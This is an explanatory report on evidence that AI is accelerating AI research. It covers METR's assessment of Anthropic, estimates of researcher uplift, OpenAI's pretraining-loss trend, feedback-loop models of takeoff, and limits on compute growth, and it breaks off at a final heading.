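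AI models now reach an expert-level answer much sooner than they used to, which is the clearest sign so far that AI is acquiring experimental taste. But the quality of their final results, regardless of how quickly they reach them, has doubled only every 14.6 months, and that rate has not increased.

The models still had weaknesses that matter in research. The best human experts measured how much results varied by chance and ignored improvements smaller than that, whereas Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether an improvement was real. Jaffe and Sherburn also hid the scoring method on four of the problems. This is closer to real research, where people often have to decide for themselves what counts as progress. The multipliers fell by about half, though with so few problems the drop was not statistically significant.

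They also checked 540 of the models' final submissions for new ideas and found no component that wasn't already in the literature. The better submissions mostly combined known methods. This fits the idea that models can make only the easier advances, but the human experts invented nothing new on these problems either. Of their submissions, 20% followed an existing recipe, 72% combined known methods and 8% modified a known method. A test of 40 hours on one chip may be too small to show whether models or people could invent something as important as the transformer.

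Choosing what to work on is a different skill, and there is weaker evidence that AI has it. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) gave six models seven recent papers and had them propose and rank small follow-up experiments. Other AI agents then attempted all 415 experiments. AI judges rated 194 of them sound, valuable and new, but only 73 of those also went beyond the original paper in a non-obvious way.

In 38% of cases, the models' first choice was the experiment the judges valued most, compared with 20% for a random pick. But taking the experiment that the model wrote down first worked almost as well, so the ranking added little. The study used only AI judges and had no human researchers for comparison, so it doesn't show whether people would have chosen better. It cites an assessment by METR in early 2026 that found no evidence that any of four leading AI companies relied on agents to set research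 agendas.

In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared AI with human researchers. They gave AI agents the literature in four fields up to the end of 2025, collected more than 90,000 research proposals, and measured how closely the proposals matched papers that researchers published in 2026. The similarity of those papers to one another served as the human level. The proposals reached only 18% of that level for ideas. They often addressed the same problems as the papers but rarely arrived at the same concrete approach.

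Several of the models were small or cheap, such as Claude Haiku 4.5, so the best models might do better. A model with good taste could also fail to predict what people will do, since a brilliant idea might resemble no human paper. But when experts rated proposals without knowing who had written them, they gave the lowest ratings to those that no human paper resembled.

Research taste may improve faster once developers train for it directly. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) describes training small models to predict which of two ideas will score better on a benchmark before anyone runs the experiment. Each comparison has a clear right answer, but choosing a research direction has none, and the direction's value may not be known for years. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026) notes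 that some earlier work measured how quickly papers gathered citations instead. Citations arrive sooner, but a model trained on them might learn what is fashionable instead of what works.

Even rapid gains in taste may not sustain an acceleration while people do much of the work. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that progress keeps accelerating if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raises research productivity by at least 15%. Suppose a company splits its research budget equally between people, experiments and AI researchers. If the recent trend in *TasteVal* applies, one extra point makes the experiments about 15% more productive. It also makes the AI researchers about 22% more productive, which is the middle of Cunningham and colleagues' range. If the people work as before, the average gain is about 12%, below the 15% needed. If the company spent nothing on people and split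 its budget equally between experiments and AI researchers, the average gain would be more than 18%.

Jaffe and Sherburn reach a similar result. With full automation, the loop sustains itself over most of the range that Cunningham and colleagues consider plausible. If a third of the spending still goes to people, the loop sustains itself only in the upper half of that range, and not at all once experiments take more than about 30% of the budget. These calculations assume that better AI does not make the remaining people faster, so they probably overstate how much those people would slow progress.

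## Is AI already speeding up AI research?

AI is already speeding up research at the leading companies, probably by a lot. In November 2026 METR, the organisation behind the time-horizon measure, concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. This does not show that an intelligence explosion has begun, because the pace of progress can double once and then stay constant.

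### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In autumn 2026, Anthropic gave METR unusual access to its research for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at the company for eleven weeks. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it free use of their models.

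Anthropic could redact anything not already public, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. It said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts, which outsiders would need in order to check the conclusions.

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast scores rose after October 2025 with how fast they rose between March 2024 and October 2025:

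| Basis of the estimate | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% range 1.5–2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

METR considered two explanations for the gap between 1.9 and 1.4, according to Bot Mutiny. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The scores also cover only well-specified tasks, and Anthropic's models score near the maximum on many of the tests.

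METR is confident that training compute did not start growing faster. It guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration, and that other factors mattered more in late 2025. If the pace of progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would be about 1.2 times the old one. METR's reasons for the 80% estimate are redacted. METR also found that AI could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life".

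METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, according to Lorica (2026) in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding too. The finding deserves some weight because METR saw the data, but it covers only one year. It also doesn't mean that compute is plentiful, because a company short of chips can still speed up if its researchers use them better.

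Anthropic's own estimates were close to METR's. In a document released in August, the company said that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic put its central estimate just below two in the private version of the document. The company considered that estimate more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speedup factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. Anthropic's safety policy treats a factor of two as a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the models Anthropic had in July may plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold already.

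### From doubled progress to tenfold uplift

If models are improving twice as fast, researchers must be working much more than twice as fast. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that their uplift is now about ten. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence. The estimate takes three steps:

1. Capability depends on training compute as well as algorithms. Since training compute is growing no faster than before, better algorithms have to supply the whole increase. If algorithms and compute used to contribute equally, algorithms must now improve three times as fast. If algorithms used to contribute two thirds, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra allows for a range of 2 to 3.
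2. Finding better algorithms takes experiments as well as labour. If the two have equal weights and $\rho$ is 0, the pace of discovery rises with the square root of labour. Labour must therefore rise by the square of 2 to 3, or 4- to 9-fold.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. The human workforce is growing no faster than it was, so AI's contribution has to keep rising just to hold the new pace. After several months of this, Cotra puts the necessary uplift at about 10, with a lot of uncertainty.

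Running the steps in reverse shows where a tenfold uplift goes:

| What speeds up | By how much |
|---|---|
| Researchers' labour | 10 times |
| Research effort, once experimental compute is included | about 3.2 times |
| Growth of algorithmic efficiency, now that ideas are harder | 2.5 to 3 times |
| Growth of capability, once training compute is included | 2 times |

Both sides of the bottleneck debate can find support in the evidence. AI is helping researchers as much as if each of them could do ten days' work in one. But most of that gain does not carry over to the finished model, because the number of chips does not grow with the researchers' output and each discovery makes the next one harder. Anthropic's models are therefore improving much more slowly than its staff's productivity would suggest.

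The answer also depends heavily on the starting figure. Applying Cotra's first two steps to the other speed-ups that METR considered possible gives very different results (these calculations are not Cotra's):

| Speed-up of capability | Speed-up of algorithms | Uplift needed, before ideas get harder |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.45–1.6 times | 2.1–2.6 |
| 1.4 times | 1.6–1.8 times | 2.6–3.2 |
| 2 times | 2.5–3 times | 6.3–9 |
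| 3 times | 4–5 times | 16–25 |

If the estimate for all developers is more accurate than the one for Anthropic, an uplift of about three would have been enough to start the acceleration.

Cotra finds it encouraging that Anthropic staff informally report an uplift of about 12, but this is weak support because people judge their own productivity badly. METR (2026) criticised an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff for its small sample, coarse answer options and framing, and cited its own research on how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. The typical Anthropic engineer also merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though Anthropic itself calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. Even so, Kwa (2026) argues in *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x* that, under standard economic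 assumptions, the figure implies an uplift above two from coding agents alone. It is therefore fairly safe to claim an uplift of more than two by the summer, but the claim that it reaches ten by the autumn is a guess.

Doubled capability progress would also be evidence about compute bottlenecks. If labour and compute had equal weights and $\rho$ were −1, even unlimited labour could make algorithms improve at most twice as fast, which is less than the 2.5 to 3 times that doubled capability progress requires. So if METR's central estimate is right, the most severe of the compute limits discussed earlier is probably wrong. A moderate limit is still possible. With $\rho$ at −0.4, researchers would need an uplift of 11 to 22 instead of 6 to 9, even without accounting for ideas getting harder to find, and the uplift of 12 that staff reported is within that range. This inference, which neither Cotra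 nor METR makes, assumes that experimental compute has not started growing faster. METR's finding about training compute does not establish that.

### The 15% threshold and the 9% estimate

In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues asked whether better AI improves research enough to keep progress accelerating by itself. They multiply three numbers, and a product above 1 means the acceleration sustains itself.

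The first is the returns to research, $r$. They assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both tripled each year, so $r$ is 1. The second is the number of ECI points that a company gains from better algorithms. From past models, they estimate that the score rises by 6.5 points whenever effective compute grows by a factor of $e$ (about 2.7), which is 4.5 points per doubling. The third, $x$, is the proportional rise in research effort for each extra point, and it is the one that nobody has measured. The condition is

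$$1 \times x \times 6.5 > 1$$

so $x$ must be above about 0.15. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so adopting it would have to make Anthropic's research 15% more productive.

The threshold is easier to understand one doubling at a time. When $r$ is 1, each doubling of efficiency takes twice as much research as the last. Each doubling also adds 4.5 points to the AI's score. If each point makes research about 15% more productive, 4.5 points roughly double the amount of research the company can do, which is just enough for the next doubling to take about as long as the last.

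To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues went back to February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding agent, Claude Code. At that time studies had not clearly shown any uplift for engineers, and one influential experiment had found that AI slowed them down. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and in an April 2026 survey Anthropic's engineers reported an uplift of 4. Spreading a fourfold gain evenly over 16 points gives

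$$4^{1/16} \approx 1.09$$

or 9% per point. At that rate, a doubling of efficiency would let a company do only about 1.5 times as much research, when the next doubling needed twice as much.

Even 9% is probably too high for the period it covers. Cunningham and colleagues think the survey answers are very likely inflated, and a percentage increase in human labour raises total research by a smaller percentage. But 9% is an average over more than a year, and they expect the effect to be growing. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

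Later figures do not clearly change the result. If the uplift had risen to 12 with no further gain in capability, the same calculation would give 17% per point, just above the threshold. But the models also improved. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a forum post that redraws METR's graph, puts the recent trend at Anthropic at 29 points a year. At that rate, even if the whole twelvefold uplift had arrived within one year, it would again come to about 9% per point. The rise from 4 in April to 12 in October alone, over roughly 14 or 15 points, gives about 8%. These are new, rough calculations that combine two informal surveys with Anthropic's index, whose points may not be worth the same as Epoch's. They do suggest that a large uplift is less impressive when capability has also risen a lot.

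The threshold is at least as uncertain as the estimate. Published figures that count improvements to every stage of training include 3.5-fold and tenfold annual growth in algorithmic efficiency. If efficiency grew tenfold a year while research effort tripled, $r$ would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%, so 9% would be enough. Tadepalli's simulations were most sensitive to efficiency growth for much the same reason.

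A feedback loop that is too weak to sustain itself can still speed up progress a lot. Suppose that the usual growth in staff and chips would produce one unit of progress a year, and that each unit improves AI enough to add another half unit. That half adds a quarter, the quarter adds an eighth, and so on, until progress levels off at two units a year. In the calibration by Cunningham and colleagues, 9% per point would give a loop a little under 60% as strong as it needs to be to sustain itself, which is enough to more than double the growth of algorithmic efficiency. METR's doubling is therefore compatible with a loop below the threshold. With such a loop, progress would slow down if staff and chips stopped growing, whereas a self-sustaining loop would keep it going.

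### How much of the work can AI do alone?

AI companies also report how much research their agents do, and the share is rising quickly. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents completed without help an estimated 46% of the tasks researchers gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Performance varied a lot by type of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved writing inference code, the software that runs finished models.

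A success rate overstates or understates the time saved, depending on how long it takes to check the work. Suppose a task would take a person three hours, checking the agent's attempt takes half an hour, and the person starts from scratch if the attempt failed. With a success rate of 25%, the average task takes 2.75 hours, which saves only 15 minutes. At 46% it takes about 2.1 hours, and at 79% about 1.1 hours. Gains in reliability therefore become more valuable as agents approach perfect performance, which is one way uplift could grow faster than the success rate. Real failures usually waste less time than this, because people can correct an agent partway through. OpenAI reported in September that, from January to July, people had stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

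Researchers are using agents far more than they did. The median researcher at OpenAI used more than \$600 worth of AI a day in mid-August and \$2,400 worth in October, at the prices customers pay, and the heaviest users reached \$23,000. These figures measure effort, though, and an agent can use a lot of computing power without finding anything useful. Experiments per researcher also reached a record high in August, but OpenAI had more chips by then too.

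OpenAI's records also suggest that a shortage of compute was limiting its researchers' work. In August 2026 the company restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons, and in the following week the chips allocated to reinforcement learning on models of that class fell by 59%. Work on other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity, so researchers evidently had plenty of other experiments waiting. OpenAI expects compute to become a more important limit as agents remove other limits, and it expects its researchers to spend more of their time on the tasks that are hardest to automate.

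Anthropic measures how much research Claude leads while people supervise. In September 2026, the company estimated that this share had grown from under 1% in February to 26% in August. The estimate uses ratings from Anthropic's own models, and Claude can lead a piece of work without making an important discovery. METR found that AI could not yet contribute highly significant advances on its own, which suggests that much of this 26% is less important than the work people still lead.

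There is some evidence that AI's judgement is improving as well as its output. Cunningham and colleagues cite a comparison of research decisions in which Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from half the time for Claude models from 2025. As AI does more of the work, research would speed up much more if that work included decisions like these.

### The break in OpenAI's pretraining record

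Benchmarks and surveys are indirect measures of research progress. OpenAI has published a more direct one, a record of how well its models predict text before any reinforcement learning. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, released these figures partly to propose them as a shared safety measure for AI companies. The measure, called loss or log-perplexity, is

$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p_i$$

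where $p_i$ is the probability that the model gave to the $i$-th token before seeing it, and $n$ is the number of tokens. A model that predicted every token with certainty would have a loss of zero.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses the losses of 13 OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 in 2022 to those of late 2026, which OpenAI tested on the same sample of its own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, 7.1 times as fast. Ordinary scaling laws would predict a slowdown, because each doubling of compute reduces the loss by less than the one before.

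AI may have begun to find better pretraining methods, or OpenAI may simply have been catching up. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, points out that OpenAI had reportedly failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years. Greg Brockman, the company's president, described the model that came out around the time of the break as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If OpenAI was catching up, it fixed its problems, applied a backlog of ordinary human discoveries and then trained on chips it had been unable to use well. The loss would fall steeply for a while and then return to roughly its old trend. gw presents this as the default hypothesis, not an established fact, and nothing in the public record rules it out.

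The break might also come partly from how progress was measured. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), from the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects an artefact, though the post is sceptical. OpenAI admits that the sample of code is small. It also changed how its models split text into tokens when it introduced GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so this change could have hidden some progress and made the early trend look flatter. But the change came about two years before the break, so it cannot explain the steep fall after the break.

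Even a real break in loss need not mean a break in capability. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3, a later OpenAI model trained to reason at length, had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of that 22-point gain came from reinforcement learning, which the loss does not measure. The loss of OpenAI's models barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the models improved greatly. The company may have made most of its gains in one part of training until 2025 and in another part since then.

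The capability indices do not show the same break. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR suggested in December that this may be because models differ in how much they gain from writing more tokens before they answer. A model that predicts each token better would then not necessarily improve by the same amount when it can reason before answering. This is only a hypothesis. But as long as the indices and the loss show different trends, the sevenfold figure is poor evidence that AI as a whole is improving seven times as fast.

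Kaplan (2026) has since published Anthropic's loss curve as well, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. With records from several companies, researchers could check whether a break appears only at the company that had fallen behind or at all of them at about the same time, as one would expect if AI were speeding up research across the industry.

### A jump, a faster pace or a runaway

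The same rise in scores is consistent with three very different futures. Suppose a company's models used to gain 15 points a year and gained 29 in the past year. A one-time jump would have added 14 points on top of the usual progress. A permanent speed-up would keep the pace at 29 points a year. If progress fed on itself, the pace might rise by the same factor again each year:

| | Points gained in year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
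|---|---|---|---|
| One-time jump | 29 | 15 | 15 |
| Permanently faster pace | 29 | 29 | 29 |
| Pace keeps rising | 29 | 56 | 108 |

These figures are illustrative, but METR is roughly at the end of the first column. Cotra notes that if the acceleration compounds, simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year, but one year of faster progress is not enough to tell whether it will compound.

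A large model could account for some of the rise by itself. Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic's public releases alone could fit a single jump at Claude Mythos followed by progress at the old pace. Adding the company's unreleased models makes a pure jump much harder to defend. dprkay finds that a jump at Mythos followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier pace still fits well. dprkay also expects a delay between a better model's arrival and its effect on the next one. If so, Mythos can't have caused its own high score, and most of its contribution to research should appear in later models.

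In Cunningham and Shetty's apple-picking model, each new generation of agents would produce one such jump. Several releases in quick succession could look like a steadily faster pace even if no generation helped the next one enough to sustain the speedup.

More scores will help only if companies also publish what went into each model. If progress speeds up for three years, the cause might be a growing feedback loop or extra chips. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies for their growth in algorithmic efficiency, the split of research spending between people, experiments and AI, and the share of technical advances that AI produced. Training compute for models since 2024 would be especially useful. If OpenAI released it alongside the loss record, researchers could calculate how much of the steep fall in loss came from larger training runs and how much from better methods.

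A company could also measure the feedback directly by randomly giving some research teams its newest model and others an older one. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a similar randomised trial. At 29 points a year, Anthropic's models gain about 4.5 points every eight weeks, so the older model would need to be only two months out of date. If $r$ is 1, teams using the newer model would have to do about twice as much research as the others for the acceleration to sustain itself. If each point raised research output by 9%, they would do about one and a half times as much. The company would have to give both groups the same number of chips and measure research by how much compute each team's discoveries saved in a full-sized model, not by lines of code.

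## If software progress stalls, can more chips keep AI accelerating?

A shortage of compute limits research only while the number of chips stays fixed. AI companies get more chips every year, so researchers who have run out of compute for experiments can run more when the next chips arrive. If better AI also makes those deliveries bigger or earlier, progress could start accelerating again after a software intelligence explosion has stalled.

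### What new chips do for a stalled software loop

Let $S$ be algorithmic efficiency and $H$ the amount of compute, and suppose that AI does all the research:

$$\frac{dS}{dt} \propto S^{0.6}H^{0.6}$$

A 1% rise in either software efficiency or hardware, $H$, speeds up software research by 0.6%. If $H$ is fixed, software progress can accelerate only if that figure is above 1%, so each doubling of efficiency takes about 1.3 times as long as the one before.

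If compute grows 2.5-fold a year, close to the recent rate, software progress no longer fades. It settles at 1.5 doublings for every doubling of compute, because at that ratio the help from new chips exactly offsets the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Efficiency then grows about fourfold a year and effective compute about tenfold, a little slower than the recent pace for leading models. The exponents are invented, but any software loop below the threshold multiplies the benefit of new chips, even though it can't keep speeding itself up.

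A stall would therefore look less like a halt than like a return to something near today's pace, starting from much more capable AI.

### Revenue buys chips

The simplest way for AI progress to lead to more chips is through revenue. A better model brings in more money, which the company spends on chips and data for the next model. Cunningham and colleagues consider it self-evident that this already happens at individual companies. Capability could accelerate this way even without AI research or better algorithms, if 1% more training compute brought in more than 1% more revenue and the company spent all of that revenue on more training compute.

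In Cunningham and colleagues' full model, progress accelerates if the strengths of the software loop and the revenue loops add up to more than 1. Their 9% estimate puts the software loop at a little under 0.6, so the revenue loops would have to supply a little over 0.4. Whether they do is unknown, because the calculation requires five more elasticities, including how much output rises with capability. Cunningham and colleagues left the revenue loops out of their own estimate, partly because these loops are slower.

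A single company can also grow faster than the industry by outbidding everyone else. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world's total tripled in 2025. But if both rates continued, a company that started with a tenth of the world's chips would own all of them after eight years, and could then grow no faster than the chip industry.

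Customers and researchers also compete for the same chips. Sevilla (2026) found in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply. Revenue from this demand pays for next year's chips, but serving customers leaves fewer chips for experiments in the meantime.

### Two weak loops can make a strong one

AI could also increase the supply of chips directly, by designing better ones or by controlling robots that build factories. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) modeled when feedback loops like these make growth accelerate. In their model, progress in one field makes research in other fields more productive, and higher output funds more research. Growth accelerates if the loops together overcome diminishing returns, even if none could alone.

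The example above shows why. Suppose AI now improves compute in the same way as it improves software:

$$\frac{dH}{dt} \propto S^{0.6}H^{0.6}$$

If $S$ and $H$ start out equal and rise together, the exponents add up to 1.2, which is above the threshold:

| | Months for each successive doubling of efficiency |
|---|---|
| Software loop only, compute fixed | 12, 16, 21, 28 … |
| Both loops | 12, 10.4, 9.1, 7.9 … |

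The loops have to help each other. If better chips sped up software research but better software did nothing for chips, both would slow down. For two loops that are each below 1, the condition is

$$m_{SH}\,m_{HS} > (1-m_{SS})(1-m_{HH})$$

Here $m_{SS}$ and $m_{HH}$ are the strengths of the two loops on their own. The links between them are $m_{SH}$, the boost that compute gives to software research, and $m_{HS}$, the boost that software gives to the growth of compute. In the example, the left side is 0.36 and the right side is 0.16, so links of just over 0.4 in each direction would have been enough.

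In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues found that fully automating software research and automating only 5% of other sectors leads to infinite growth within six years. Bottlenecks do not overturn this result as long as AI takes over new tasks fast enough, but sceptics doubt that it will. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* puts the condition more plainly, saying that each dollar spent on running AI must eventually return more than a dollar of output.

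Forethought very roughly estimates a 50% chance that the software loop would accelerate by itself, 75% for software and chip technology together, and 90% with chip production added, leaving aside obstacles such as regulation and war. The estimate for chip production is high because robots may be able to build everything that a robot factory needs. If they can, doubling the number of robots doubles how many more they can build in the same time, which produces steady exponential growth. Any improvement in the robots then makes growth accelerate. Scarce raw materials would work against this, though Forethought notes that innovation has more than made up for such scarcity in the past.

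Chip quality and production also have a lot of room to grow. Forethought estimates that chips could become about 100 times better with the current kind of technology and perhaps a million times better in all, and that chip production on Earth could grow about 100,000-fold.

### How long each lap takes

We can use these conditions to judge whether progress would accelerate, but not how soon. In models of this type, an improvement usually takes effect at once, but a real chip factory takes years to build.

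In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) shows that growth cannot become infinite by any date unless the time a feedback loop takes to complete one cycle, its generation time, shrinks rapidly towards zero. If each cycle takes two years, and successive cycles multiply capability by 10, 100 and 1,000, capability rises a millionfold in six years. This is faster than exponential growth, but capability is still finite at every date. The six-year singularity of Davidson and colleagues is therefore hard to take literally, although very fast growth remains possible.

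Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimated most of the times below in 2025. The first two rows come from Forethought:

| Step | Usual time |
|---|---|
| Training a new leading model | about 3 months |
| Bringing a new chip technology into factories and producing enough chips | many months |
| Buying tens of thousands of chips | about 6 months |
| Building a data centre | 1–2 years |
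| Building a very large data centre or power plant | 2–3 years |
| Re-equipping a chip factory | about 2 years |
| Building a new leading-edge chip factory | 4–5 years |

Designing a leading chip also takes years, but much of that is thinking, which AI could speed up. More thinking helps less with other steps, such as getting new factory equipment, which comes mostly from the Dutch company ASML and takes 12 to 18 months to arrive. Still, the work can sometimes go faster than usual. Elon Musk's company xAI built its Colossus data centre, with over 100,000 chips, in 122 days.

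Suppose each round of improvement multiplies effective compute tenfold, so a thousandfold gain takes three rounds. With software alone, three rounds would take nine months if each required three months of training. With better chip technology, they would take three years if AI designed the chips almost instantly but producing and installing them took a year. With new factories, they would take 12 to 15 years at today's speeds. Even if the first round of construction took five years and AI halved the time after each round, all three would take almost nine years.

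Whether a takeoff lasts months or years depends mostly on whether the software loop can accelerate by itself. If it can, the slower chip loops hardly matter at first; otherwise, their delays set the overall pace.

Companies could avoid some of the waiting by combining several rounds of expansion into one. Epoch AI doubts that investors would pay for this, because a thousandfold increase in compute would cost at least a thousand times as much and nobody knows what it would earn. It expects companies to expand perhaps tenfold, then check the returns before deciding whether to expand again. Each tenfold increase also makes the wait about a year longer, since bigger projects need new data centres, then new power plants, then new factories. On the 2025 trend, OpenAI would have a trillion dollars' worth of compute around 2030, but Epoch AI estimated that longer waits would delay this until about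 2035.

### How fast is computing capacity growing?

In January 2026 the world's AI chips had the computing power of more than 15 million Nvidia H100s, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). They needed over 10 gigawatts of electricity, about twice as much as New York City uses.

*Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* (Emberson) estimated that the world's total AI computing power had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You, October 2026) found that the combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, growth in the total must slow towards that rate. After tripling in 2025, the total would grow about 2.7-fold in 2026 and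 2.6-fold in 2027.

Epoch AI sees some evidence that growth is slowing further, but it isn't statistically significant and may reflect a lull between two generations of Nvidia chips. Meanwhile, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that shipments of TPUs, the AI chips that Broadcom makes with Google, doubled in computing power between the second and third quarters of 2026.

Raw computing power may also understate what matters most for automated research, which is how many AI researchers the world could run. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that the capacity to run AI agents grew much faster than computing power, which rose 2.6-fold over the same period.

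*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that adding more chips and using better ones each raised the computing performance of leading systems 1.6-fold a year. If factories could no longer increase their output but chip designs kept improving at the same rate, those improvements would support growth of only 1.6-fold a year.

### What might slow it down

Data centre construction already faces shortages of workers and gas turbines, limits on the electricity grid, slow permits and widespread local opposition, according to The Week's *Data centers* (2026), a digest of press reports. In New Mexico, state regulators blocked a gas pipeline for Oracle's Project Jupiter, and Oracle issued a legal notice to protect itself if the project is late or cancelled. Google halted work on two data centres in Finland after a local outcry led to an environmental review. Goldman Sachs estimates that only half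 of planned capacity may be built in the near term.

Building only half of the planned capacity need not halve growth, because companies announce more than they expect to build. If they planned to add five times as much capacity as the year before and built half of it, they would still match the recent 2.5-fold growth. But a delay in one part of the supply chain can leave the rest idle. For example, a company whose data centre is late may have to store chips it has already paid for.

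Electricity could become a tighter limit. At today's efficiency, 50 times as much compute would need more than 500 gigawatts, roughly the average electricity use of the whole United States. At 2.5-fold annual growth, the world would have that much compute in a little over four years. Chips are getting more efficient, though. By Epoch AI's count, the largest data centre's computing power has doubled every seven months since August 2024, while its *AI data centers* reports that the record for power capacity has doubled every ten months. Together, these rates imply about 1.4 times as much computing per watt each year. If that continued, the same compute would need about 110 gigawatts, still 100 gigawatts more than in January 2026.

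Memory chips may run short sooner. IDC estimates that supply agreements and AI orders already take half of the world's memory capacity. If so, AI companies could at most double their purchases by outbidding phone and computer makers. At the recent growth rate, that would cover about nine months of growth. After that, they would need more memory factories or designs that use less memory.

The last limit is the size of the economy. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan up to about \$740 billion of capital spending in 2026, according to Fortune's *Fears over \$828 billion AI capex spending spree* (October 2026). They spent about \$410 billion in 2025. Not all of this is for AI, but if the total kept growing 1.8-fold a year, it would pass a tenth of today's world output in less than five years. Spending couldn't grow much faster than the economy for long after that, so its growth would have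 to slow unless AI made the economy grow much faster.

Lenders may lose confidence well before then. Reuters (November 2026) reported in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* that the Bank considers AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". A fall in lending would weaken the revenue loop even if the technology kept improving.

### How much would a slowdown delay AI?

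Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated the delay using METR's time horizon. They assume that algorithmic progress depends on compute for experiments and not on the number of researchers, human or AI. This assumption rules out a software intelligence explosion, because software can improve only as fast as the available compute allows.

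In the model, each doubling of research compute eventually yields about 0.95 doublings of algorithmic efficiency, so effective compute doubles about 1.95 times. Each doubling of effective compute lengthens the time horizon by about 0.45 doublings, so the horizon doubles about 0.9 times. Because the ratio of horizon doublings to compute doublings stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon. Counting human researchers as well makes little difference: the horizon's growth rate falls by about 45% instead of 50%.

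The link between compute and the time horizon was roughly constant across about four orders of magnitude of training compute in two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, with some levelling off at the high end of that range. Each family contains models of different sizes trained in the same way.

The forecast uses OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute grows at about its old rate until 2028 and then more slowly. AI would then complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. With 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. More distant milestones slip further because more of the progress towards them falls in the slow period. If growth halves after three years, a milestone that was four years away takes five, and one that was eight years away takes 13. Including the levelling off would delay even week-long tasks by seven years instead of two.

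The forecast's dates are probably too late, because it assumes that the time horizon doubles every seven months, when it has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. A bigger challenge to the forecast is METR's finding that Anthropic's pace of progress roughly doubled, mostly because of AI, without faster growth in training compute. In a model where extra research labour adds nothing, that should not happen unless compute for experiments grew faster. The forecast is more useful for showing what happens if experiments do limit AI research, in which case a modest slowdown in chip supply pushes the dates back by years.

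### A rescue or a chance to respond

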